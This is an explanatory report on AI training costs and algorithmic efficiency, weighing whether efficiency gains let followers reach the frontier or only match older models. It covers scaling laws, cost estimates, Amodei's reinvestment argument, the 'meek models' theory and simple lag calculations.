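# Does algorithmic efficiency make the AI frontier cheaper to reach, or only cheaper to follow?

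## What it costs to train a leading model, and what efficiency changes

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train large models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, by feeding them a great deal of text, images or other data and adjusting their internal numbers, called parameters, until their predictions about the data improve. Researchers count the additions and multiplications this takes as floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total for one model is its *training compute*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros.

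Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, mostly because each generation of chips provides more computation per dollar.

Developers accept these bills because more compute predictably gives better models. *Scaling laws* describe this relationship. For language models it is close to a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that this pattern holds over several orders of magnitude. A developer who wants the same percentage improvement again therefore has to multiply its compute again. The laws cover only prediction error.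 What a model can do with a lower error, such as write working software, is harder to foresee and may appear abruptly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes this distinction between a model's performance and its capabilities.

Two developers with the same compute can produce quite different models if one has better methods. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much ability a training method yields per unit of training compute. Despite its name, it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and a newsletter from Epoch AI suggests that data might account for most of the progress. In the newsletter's graph of ability against training compute, a better method shifts the curve to the left, so a given ability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the improvement's *compute multiplier*. A 2x multiplier halves the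 compute needed for a given result. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain in efficiency, which equals the compute the old methods would have needed for the same result.

Suppose that last year a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Since then researchers have found a better network design with a 2x multiplier and a better way of filtering data with a 1.5x multiplier, which together make 3x. The developer can now produce last year's model with a third of the compute, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Or it can spend 10²⁵ FLOP again and get a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year ago. (Real multipliers are less tidy. They do not always combine by plain multiplication, and some may be larger in big training runs than in small ones.)

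Pilz and colleagues name both of these options. The *access effect* is that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys more ability over time, for large and small spenders alike. In their model, an investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, where f_h represents what the hardware delivers per dollar. Those operations yield a performance of *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. Performance as a function of money is therefore *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so costs would keep falling for a while even if nobody found a better algorithm.

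### Three targets

The *frontier* is the highest general ability that any released model has shown at a given date. It moves whenever someone releases a better model, so "reaching the frontier" can mean several things with very different costs. Suppose the model from the example was the best in the world when it came out last year.

One developer may want to match that model later. Its test scores are a fixed target, so with the 3x multiplier, matching them takes a third of the original compute.

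Another developer may want its model to match the best in the world at release. By then, the leader has also had a year to improve. If the leader has followed the recent trend and used five times as much compute, along with the new methods, its latest model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and anyone with the same methods needs that much to match it. Over the year, the compute needed to match the old model has fallen to a third, while the compute needed to match the current best has risen fivefold.

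Surpassing the best model is even harder than matching it. The target moves in both cases, but nobody has yet shown which methods will produce a better model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that companies at the frontier face many plausible lines of research and have to spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work at scale. A company further back can pick up some of the answers from publications, rumours or the behaviour of the leading models.

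The arithmetic for the current best model assumes that the leader keeps raising its spending and that everyone has the same methods, and either assumption may not hold. In the example, a developer with a private 5x multiplier could match the leader using last year's 10²⁵ FLOP. But the frontier has kept advancing. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of ability, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature had gained about 6 points a year.

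For a developer behind the frontier, the useful measure is its *lag*, the number of months since the frontier was at the level of the developer's current best model. A developer's models can get cheaper and better every year while its lag stays the same.

### Three meanings of cost

"Cost" is also ambiguous. In its narrowest sense it covers only the *final training run*, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu show how an outsider can estimate this cost by dividing the training compute by the number of operations one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price of a chip. For the example's 10²⁵ FLOP, Nvidia H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour would need about 11 million chip-hours, or $22 million. But the speed and the rent are both guesses. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15 to 35 percent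 of peak speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour for ordinary training, which put the cost of the same run anywhere from $12 million to $56 million.

A wider definition of the cost includes all the research and development behind the model: smaller-scale experiments, failed attempts, generating artificial training data, evaluation, models the company never releases, and staff pay. The widest definition covers the chips and the buildings that house them, which a company must own or rent.

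GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is the clearest example of how far apart these costs can be. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the final run at $40 million. This figure covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28 percent of their value a year and that the owner can reuse them afterwards. Cloud rental prices would give figures about twice as high, on average, across the models studied. Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 came to $90 million, not including staff. In the four models for which the paper gives a full calculation, staff accounted for between 29 and 49 percent of the total, including shares in the company. Buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million, twenty times the figure for the final run, excluding the data centre.

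All of these sums have since grown. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It also estimates the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre at about $35 billion. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Musk's company, has roughly twice that data centre's computing capacity. A company that rents its chips avoids that capital cost but still has very large running costs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

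Yet headlines about a model's cost usually give the cost of the final run, mainly because outsiders can work it out. Many developers publish a model's size and the amount of training data, or the chip-hours, which outsiders can convert to a cost using the arithmetic above. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute between final runs and everything else. The wider costs are also hard to assign to a single model, since one experiment may inform several models and the same chips go on to train the next one. The cost of the final run is a good measure of what it takes to repeat a known recipe, but not of what it took to find it. Denain and Wu add that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders might reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

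### Two early cases

The falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is easiest to see in older work on image recognition. Both cases here are old, and their models are tiny by today's standards.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. According to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost $1,112.60 in 2017 and about $4.60 in 2021, a fall of more than 99 percent.

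Algorithms account for only part of this. Hernandez and Brown observe that a price in dollars also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's capacity. They cite a contest in which the cost of reaching nearly the same accuracy, 92.9 percent, fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold in four years, so most of the saving in the contest must have come from the other sources.

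In their own measurement, Hernandez and Brown avoid the problem by counting operations. They trained a series of later networks and recorded how much compute each one needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, which means it halved every 16 months. The best of the later networks, EfficientNet, matched AlexNet after 4 passes through the training images instead of 90, and each pass took about half as many operations. The exact factor depends somewhat on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

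The 44-fold figure also covers only final training runs. EfficientNet owed much of its quality to an automated search through possible network designs, and Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that such searches widen the gap between the cost of the final run and that of the whole project.

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiply this growth by the 25-fold efficiency gain to estimate that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold, though they call the calculation speculative.

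The AlexNet figure measures *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached. *Frontier progress* is the yearly contribution of better methods to raising the best ability available, and it can't be inferred from catch-up progress. Catch-up can be measured only once the ability exists, so the 44-fold gain leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this missing part is often the larger one. They give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a human champion at the board game Go. Reaching its level by merely enlarging an earlier game-playing system could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. If they are right, better methods matter a great deal at the frontier, but that leaves open who gets to use them first.

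### The question

Mostly specialists discussed this until the winter of 2024–25, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1. According to Epoch AI, they came close to OpenAI's models on some tests while using a fraction of the training compute. The stock market reacted sharply. Some people concluded that reaching the frontier had become cheap, others that DeepSeek had matched an ability that was already some months old and getting cheaper anyway.

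When algorithmic efficiency improves, does it become cheaper to release a model that equals or surpasses the best one available at the time, counting the cost of research and hardware as well as the final training run? Or does it become cheaper only to match what the leaders have already released, and if so, how many months later?

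## The argument that leaders reinvest the savings and stay ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He accepts that better methods keep cutting the cost of any given level of ability, but argues that the leading companies respond by training stronger models, so the frontier does not get cheaper.

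He starts from the scaling laws, which he and Anthropic's other founders helped document when they worked at OpenAI. In his illustrative example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

A better method shifts this curve, so that with a 2x multiplier the 60 percent model costs $50 million. Amodei says every company at the frontier regularly finds such multipliers. Most are around 1.2x, some are around 2x, and occasionally one is around 10x.

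A company with $100 million to spend could now train the 60 percent model for $50 million and keep the rest, or it could spend the full $100 million on a stronger model. On this curve, doubling effective compute adds about 6 points, so the stronger model would solve about 66 percent of the tasks. Amodei's central claim is that companies choose the stronger model because a smarter system is so valuable. He says the savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by a company's finances.

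A rival with $10 million and the same new method also gains 6 points, going from 40 to 46 percent, so it is still 20 points behind. It could match the leader's old 60 percent for $50 million, half of what the leader paid, but by then the leader is at 66 percent.

If leaders only reinvest their savings, the cost of a frontier model stays the same, and they can still keep their lead over a rival with a fixed budget. Amodei thinks the cost rises, because companies also add new money. He repeated this soon afterwards in an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, saying that the trend towards spending more had outstripped the trend towards lower costs. He expected several companies to produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply, while several others, probably including DeepSeek, spent far more on far stronger ones.

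Amodei guesses that the curve shifts by about 4x a year. He compares this with a 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year from his former team at OpenAI, which is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time expressed as a yearly rate. He thinks progress has sped up since then, and he notes that the older figure leaves out hardware. His own guess seems to include hardware, so it covers more than algorithmic efficiency. Using the 4x rate, he judged DeepSeek-V3's low training cost to be on trend at best.

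Epoch AI has a narrower estimate, that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining falls about 3x a year, with great uncertainty. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Including improvements to later stages would make the rate higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, rejects both claims of exponential improvement, although its author calls it quick work by a non-expert.

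### When a new training method is cheap for everyone

Amodei makes one exception. Between 2020 and 2023, developers mainly scaled up pretraining. In 2024 they began scaling up a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and turns it into a reasoning model. It worked especially well for mathematics, competitive programming and other tasks whose answers are easy to check.

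Because the second stage was new, every company was still spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for a huge gain. Many companies can afford the extra $900,000. In pretraining, where spending was already high, a tenfold increase from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million.

Amodei calls this situation a "crossover point". For a time, several companies could make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this period to end quickly as companies raised their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

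A year later he described the second stage as behaving much like the first. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that performance on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks rises with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further gain again requires a multiple of the previous effort. This fits his prediction that the cheap gains would run out, but it doesn't show whether smaller developers then fell behind. He also said that what companies scale up changes every once in a while, so there may be more openings of this kind.

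### The case for export controls

The essay is also advocacy. Amodei had recently called for stronger American controls on exports of AI chips to China, and he wrote to rebut the idea that DeepSeek's success had undermined the case for them. His rebuttal relies heavily on his view that leaders turn every efficiency saving into a stronger model, so the number of chips a country has still matters a great deal. If better methods instead let anyone reach the frontier cheaply, withholding chips would achieve little. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

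He also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and depends on expensive models being worth the money. He denies that export controls are a way to avoid competition. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but outsiders can't check parts of it. For example, he reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but declines to give the exact number.

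### Why cheaper training might raise spending

The claim about reinvestment has support beyond Amodei's word. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, also written in response to DeepSeek, examines its economics. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had cited the Jevons paradox in response to the many commentators who predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips now that they could do more with each one. The paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase demand so much that total consumption rises.

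The Epoch AI essay agrees with Nadella's conclusion but not his reasoning. Most empirical studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency lowers total consumption. Results also vary by market, since more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars tends simply to save money. The Jevons paradox therefore doesn't hold in every market, and whether it holds for AI has to be judged from evidence about AI.

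The relevant quantity, according to the essay, is the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and everything else people buy, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, buyers switch enough that AI's share of the economy grows despite its lower price; if it is below one, the share shrinks. The elasticity would probably be above one for a system that can do most office work, because employers could move money from wages to AI. It might be below one for a chatbot that answers routine questions, once nearly everybody had it.

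As computation became vastly cheaper between 1959 and 2000, spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the economy to about 1 percent. That share declined after the dot-com crash, perhaps because most buyers already had the machines they needed. According to the essay, AI spending should avoid a similar decline if AI learns to automate a large share of human labour, and spending on AI compute had already grown more than a thousandfold during years of rapid efficiency gains.

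That growth shows that better efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have paid for larger models anyway. The essay's forecast also covers the whole industry, including the chips used to serve customers, so it could come true even if the leading companies fall behind.

### A formal model of access and performance

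The reasoning about who stays ahead predates DeepSeek and first concerned data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examine the intuition that large companies would lose their protection from competitors if AI systems needed less data. They model a system's performance as a function *f*(*d*) of the amount of data, *d*, and assume that more data always helps, but with diminishing returns beyond some point.

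If a better method raises performance from *f*(*d*) to *f*(*a* × *d*), where *d* is the amount of data a company has and *a* is greater than one, every company gets the performance that *a* times as much data would have given it before. This produces both the access effect and the performance effect, with data in place of compute. If all the companies use the same algorithms and keep the same data, their ranking does not change, and the company with the most data still has the best system.

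Tucker and colleagues also consider *f*(*d* + *c*), where the improvement works like a fixed amount of extra data for everyone. This could describe transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one source of data to a different task. The order of competitors again stays the same, but the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Suppose the leader has 100 units of data and a follower has 10. A method that doubles the value of data puts them at 200 and 20, so the leader still has ten times as much. A method that adds 10 units puts them at 110 and 20, so the leader has only 5.5 times as much.

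Pilz and colleagues apply the idea to spending on compute. In their formula, *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)), progress in hardware and algorithms raises the performance that every investment buys. At any given time, a larger investment still buys better performance than a smaller one.

They imagine three kinds of developer: large investors trying to advance the frontier, secondary developers with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little money. All three want a model with a new "Capability X", which appears above a certain level of performance. At first nobody can afford it. The large investors can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary developers after a second, and the individuals and academic groups after a third. But by then the same gains have taken the large investors well past Capability X, so they keep their lead.

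For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues explicitly assume in their example that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. A leader that publishes its model's parameters immediately gives others the model's capabilities, even if they couldn't afford to train such a model themselves. Pilz and colleagues also note that a lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling.

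The model is conceptual and its curves do not come from data, so it can show that a persistent lead is compatible with the rapid spread of ability, but not how large the lead will be. It has one advantage over Amodei's essay as evidence, because Pilz and colleagues published it in 2023, before there was a DeepSeek shock to explain. (A shorter version followed at the AAAI conference in 2025.) Heim, a co-author of the model, and Huang later applied it to DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that the efficiency gains that had helped a smaller company would probably also let others build more powerful systems on larger clusters of chips.

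### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Neither Amodei nor Pilz and colleagues give a formula for converting a gap in compute into a lag. The one below is a deliberately simple illustration made for this report.

Let *a* be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and *b* the yearly growth in the leader's training compute. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of *ab* every year. Suppose that a follower always has 1/*r* of the leader's compute, that both use the same methods, and that equal effective compute gives equal ability. The follower's best model now matches the one that the leader had *L* years ago, when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of *r*. Over those *L* years the leader's effective compute grew by (*ab*)^*L*, so:

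(*ab*)^*L* = *r*

Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

*L* = ln *r* / (ln *a* + ln *b*)

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, *r* = 10. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so *a* = 3. This example assumes that the leader's compute grows fourfold a year (*b* = 4), a little below the fivefold yearly growth for leading language models since 2020. The leader's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the follower's lag is ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

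A company with ten times the compute is less than a year ahead because the frontier moves so fast that a tenfold increase takes less than a year. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagined the United States two years ahead of China and using six months of that lead to make its systems safe. With the same growth rates and shared methods, a two-year lead would take 144 times as much compute.

The 11-month lag stays constant only because the follower's compute also grows fourfold every year. A developer that started level with the leader but kept its compute flat would fall behind by nearly 7 more months each year, even as its own models kept getting better. After two years, better methods alone would have raised its effective compute 9-fold, while the leader's would have grown 144-fold. The leader would have reached 9-fold growth after ln 9 / ln 12 years, or about 10.6 months, so the developer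 would be about 13 months behind.

In these examples, the leader stays ahead by reinvesting its savings. If it took them all as cash instead, it would cut its compute by two-thirds every year and keep producing models of the same ability. A follower that started with a tenth of the leader's original compute, and kept that amount constant, would then catch up in about 25 months.

Changing the rate of efficiency gains, with compute growth held at fourfold, has a less obvious effect:

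| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Lag after two years of flat compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 24 months |
| 3x | 11 months | 13 months |
| 10x | 7 months | 9 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag in both cases, but the compute gap stays at 10-fold in the middle column and 16-fold in the last. On Amodei's illustrative curve, a 10-fold gap always corresponds to 20 points. So a follower that is 7 months behind in the last row scores 20 points below the leader's current model, the same as one that is 20 months behind in the first row. The lag is shorter because the leader takes less time to gain those 20 points. A shorter lag therefore doesn't by itself show that a follower is catching up in resources, or that matching the current best model has become cheaper relative to what the leader spends.

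### What has to be true

The argument assumes that developers share methods equally, that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, that greater ability keeps its value, and that leaders can keep raising their spending.

Equal sharing is a convenient assumption that Pilz and colleagues themselves doubt. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery. Some large companies also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper compute than their rivals can buy. In the first worked example, a private 3x multiplier would extend the leader's advantage from 11 months to about 16, or cut it to about 6 if the follower had the multiplier instead. One of the rare 10x multipliers that Amodei mentions would bring the follower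 level with the leader for as long as the follower could keep the method secret.

Followers may also be able to save in ways that leaders can't. They can start from a model whose parameters someone else has published, or train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The Epoch AI essay says that distillation largely produces an access effect, since it helps reproduce an existing ability, but that the main technical innovations in DeepSeek-V3 should improve models at the largest scales too.

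In the lag formula, *a* is also the same for every developer. But a technique might save a factor of three in a small training run and a factor of ten in a very large one, in which case the leader would pull further ahead each time the field adopted a new technique. A technique might equally help small runs most, as in Tucker and colleagues' additive version, where the same fixed bonus matters more to a developer with fewer resources.

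The argument depends heavily on its premise about value. In Amodei's example each further 20 points costs ten times as much as the previous 20, so companies will keep paying only if the benefits of extra ability also grow very steeply. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asserts in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the social and economic value of linear increases in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, though his company, like Amodei's, needs that investment.

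Tucker and colleagues offer a narrower reason why large companies might keep paying for improvements. The same improvement is worth more to a firm that already has products and customers. If a better algorithm makes users 5 percent more active, a company with a billion users gains far more than one with a million. That gives large firms a stronger incentive to buy the next improvement, but only while users can still notice it.

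Even if greater ability keeps its value, leaders may be unable to keep raising their spending at the same rate. Amodei's essay says that a company's finances limit how much it can put into smarter models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning to spend less than some of its rivals because Amodei was confident about the technology but less sure when the revenue would arrive, and he said that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

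Chip production also limits how fast leaders can add compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had been increasing their compute faster than the world was. Within a few years, the top developers might hold so much of the world's AI compute that their growth would depend more directly on how fast manufacturers could produce chips. Investment in AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production enough for developers to keep growing at their earlier pace would require dramatic economic changes.

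How a slowdown would affect the lag depends on who slows down. If everyone's compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind instead of 11, because the frontier would be moving more slowly. If only the leader slowed to twofold while the follower kept growing fourfold, the gap in compute would halve every year and disappear in a little over three years.

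## Theories on which the gap closes or widens

Amodei expects leaders to stay ahead as long as they keep buying more compute. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson start from the same scaling laws but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that each further unit of compute improves a model by less, so models trained on modest budgets, which they call "meek", will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones.

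### Diminishing returns

Their measure of performance is *loss*, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. It can't fall below a certain floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They use a published scaling law for language models:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is effective compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the floor. Only the excess loss, the part above the floor, depends on compute.

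If the exponent is rounded to −0.15, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always has 10^0.15, or 1.41, times the leader's excess loss. When the leader's excess loss is 0.50, the follower's is 0.71. Once both have 100 times as much effective compute, these losses halve to 0.25 and 0.35. The difference between them shrinks from 0.21 to 0.10, while the ratio stays the same.

The follower in the paper is much weaker than this one, since it spends only $1,000 on training every year. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x a year), so the follower's effective compute grows about 4-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

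At first the leader pulls away. The difference in loss then peaks and starts to shrink, because the leader has used up most of the possible improvement while the follower still has plenty left. If *h*, *g* and *s* are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending, the peak comes after

*t* = ln[ln(*hgs*) / ln(*hg*)] / (0.155 × ln *s*)

years, which is 3.3 years with these numbers. By then the leader is spending about $70,000 and the difference in loss is about 0.20. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million, still against $1,000, and the difference is down to 0.09.

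Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 bought a state-of-the-art model in 2017, so the peak for that budget has passed. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of their work for a general audience, suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived. But the timing depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years.

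Unlike the difference in loss, the follower's lag in time keeps growing, by almost six months every year. After ten years, the $1,000 model matches what the leader had after about five. So the meek models argument and Amodei's both imply that a developer with a flat budget falls ever further behind in time, but they differ on whether being five years behind will still matter.

The paper's own data give only partial support. On one benchmark, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words) have moved closer to the best models overall. But that is the price of using a model, which someone else may have spent heavily to train. When the researchers used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, though the gap seemed constant or growing.

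### What a small difference in loss is worth

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference in loss may hide a large difference in ability. For example, learning arithmetic barely lowers a model's average loss, because sums make up a tiny share of ordinary text. They also assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and artificial training data, from which a model can learn things that no human text contains. This is a serious limitation, since leading developers now rely on both.

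*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, shows that the gap can close on one measure of an ability and grow on another. If a model must get every step of a long task right and has a chance ε of error at each step, it has a 50 percent chance of completing roughly 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task it can complete with the same chance of success.

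The table applies this to the leader and follower with a tenfold gap in compute, assuming that errors fall in proportion to excess loss and that the leader starts with an error rate of 1 percent per step.

| Measure | Leader now | Follower now | Leader after 100x | Follower after 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Errors per step | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
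| Success on a ten-step task | 90.4% | 86.7% | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| Steps completed half the time | 69 | 49 | 138 | 98 |

The leader's advantage on the ten-step task falls from nearly 4 percentage points to about 2, but its lead in the length of task it can complete doubles from 20 steps to 40. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few steps would soon stop noticing which model wrote it, while one who wants to hand over a whole project would keep paying for the better model.

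Fogelson and colleagues derive a rule for when the gap between a leader and a follower closes, assuming that effective compute grows exponentially for both but faster for the leader. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, the gap eventually closes because both approach the same limit. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild technical condition). Hardly any useful measure grows that slowly. Even one that gains a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute grows much faster, and on such a measure the leader's advantage over a fixed-budget follower keeps increasing.

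Amodei's example has this shape, with scores rising 20 points for every tenfold increase in spending. But the points are the percentage of a set of coding tasks solved, so the line would reach 100 percent at $10 billion and has to flatten by then. Beyond that, the leader could stay ahead only on harder tasks.

The rule concerns the long run. The gap on a test widens before it closes, and the widening can take years. The rule also bears on Amodei's case for export controls. According to Fogelson and colleagues, restricting a rival's chips only delays the rival where performance has a limit, but can keep it behind indefinitely where performance has no limit.

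### Performance ceilings

Performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling quite early. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which classifiers have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. A leader gains almost nothing by putting its efficiency savings into a better digit reader. A follower still benefits from falling costs and catches up.

A ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled device responds only to a fixed list of commands, better recognition of rare words doesn't make it more useful. The model may still improve on technical measures, but customers have no reason to pay for the improvement.

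Performance reaches its ceiling later on long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and then considered hypothetical jobs that required up to five correct answers in a row. The more answers the job required, the longer the leader's advantage lasted.

When models reach the ceiling on one task, that task becomes cheap for everyone. Matching the best general model can still be expensive, because developers move on to harder problems, as they did after digit recognition hit its ceiling two decades ago. It would become cheap only if the best models could already do every useful task, or if the remaining tasks weren't worth the cost of a stronger model.

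### When being slightly better is enough

Even near a ceiling, a small lead can be worth a lot in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where being slightly faster lets one trader take a profit before the others, and court cases, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. In the extreme case, a government contract might go to the highest-scoring model, however small its lead. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their convergence result doesn't cover such rewards, so the model with more compute may still win every time even when the two are almost identical.

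In some games, a lead can persist as both sides improve. Researchers have found that a program's playing strength in the board game Hex grows as a power of its training compute. If strength means the odds of winning, a program twice as strong as its opponent wins two games in three. A constant tenfold advantage in compute then gives a constant winning rate, until both programs get close to perfect play. In chess against a human, however, a supercomputer has no advantage over a cheap smartphone, because an engine on the phone can already beat the world champion.

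A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe how a company can build its models into products that people already use, which makes switching inconvenient, or use early profits to grow until its costs per customer are lower than its competitors'. Because of these *winner-takes-all effects*, a follower could reach the frontier and still earn little from it. The effects also give leaders a reason to keep spending on small improvements, which makes the frontier more expensive to reach.

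### If leaders can't keep raising their spending

Shortages of chips, power or money could end the growth in leaders' spending. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect by stopping that growth after five years, and found that it changed the difference in loss only a little. With their numbers, the difference after ten years is 0.06 instead of 0.09. The lag levels off at about 4.7 years because, once spending stops growing, both developers improve only through shared progress in hardware and algorithms.

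So a halt in spending isn't enough to let a follower catch up. The follower must increase its own compute while the leader can't, or the leader must hit a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue especially important. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify exponential spending, but if it levels off, the gap in compute could start to shrink.

### Models that speed up research

These theories take the rate of progress in algorithms as given. Leading models might speed up that progress, and their owners would benefit first. Pilz and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a 2023 footnote. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI argued that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Epoch AI described the gains from using models in research at that time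 as perhaps noticeable, but not game-changing.

How much this would help a leader depends on how fast its discoveries spread. Suppose again that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and that both increase their compute fourfold a year. Normally, efficiency triples every year. If the leader's models double the speed of its research, the leader makes two years of progress in one, and its efficiency rises ninefold.

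| When the follower gets the leader's new methods | Lag at normal speed | Lag if the leader's research is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 11 months | 8 months |
| A year later | 16 months | 15 months |
| Never, so its own efficiency still triples | 11 months | 26 months after five years, and growing |

In the top row, faster research shortens the lag, as in the earlier examples with shared methods. In the middle row, the lag hardly changes, but the follower is further behind in ability because the gap in effective compute grows from 30-fold to 90-fold. If the methods never spread, the gap in effective compute triples every year, even though the ratio of actual compute stays at ten to one.

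OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some evidence about the speed-up itself. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher running them was the highest since records began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

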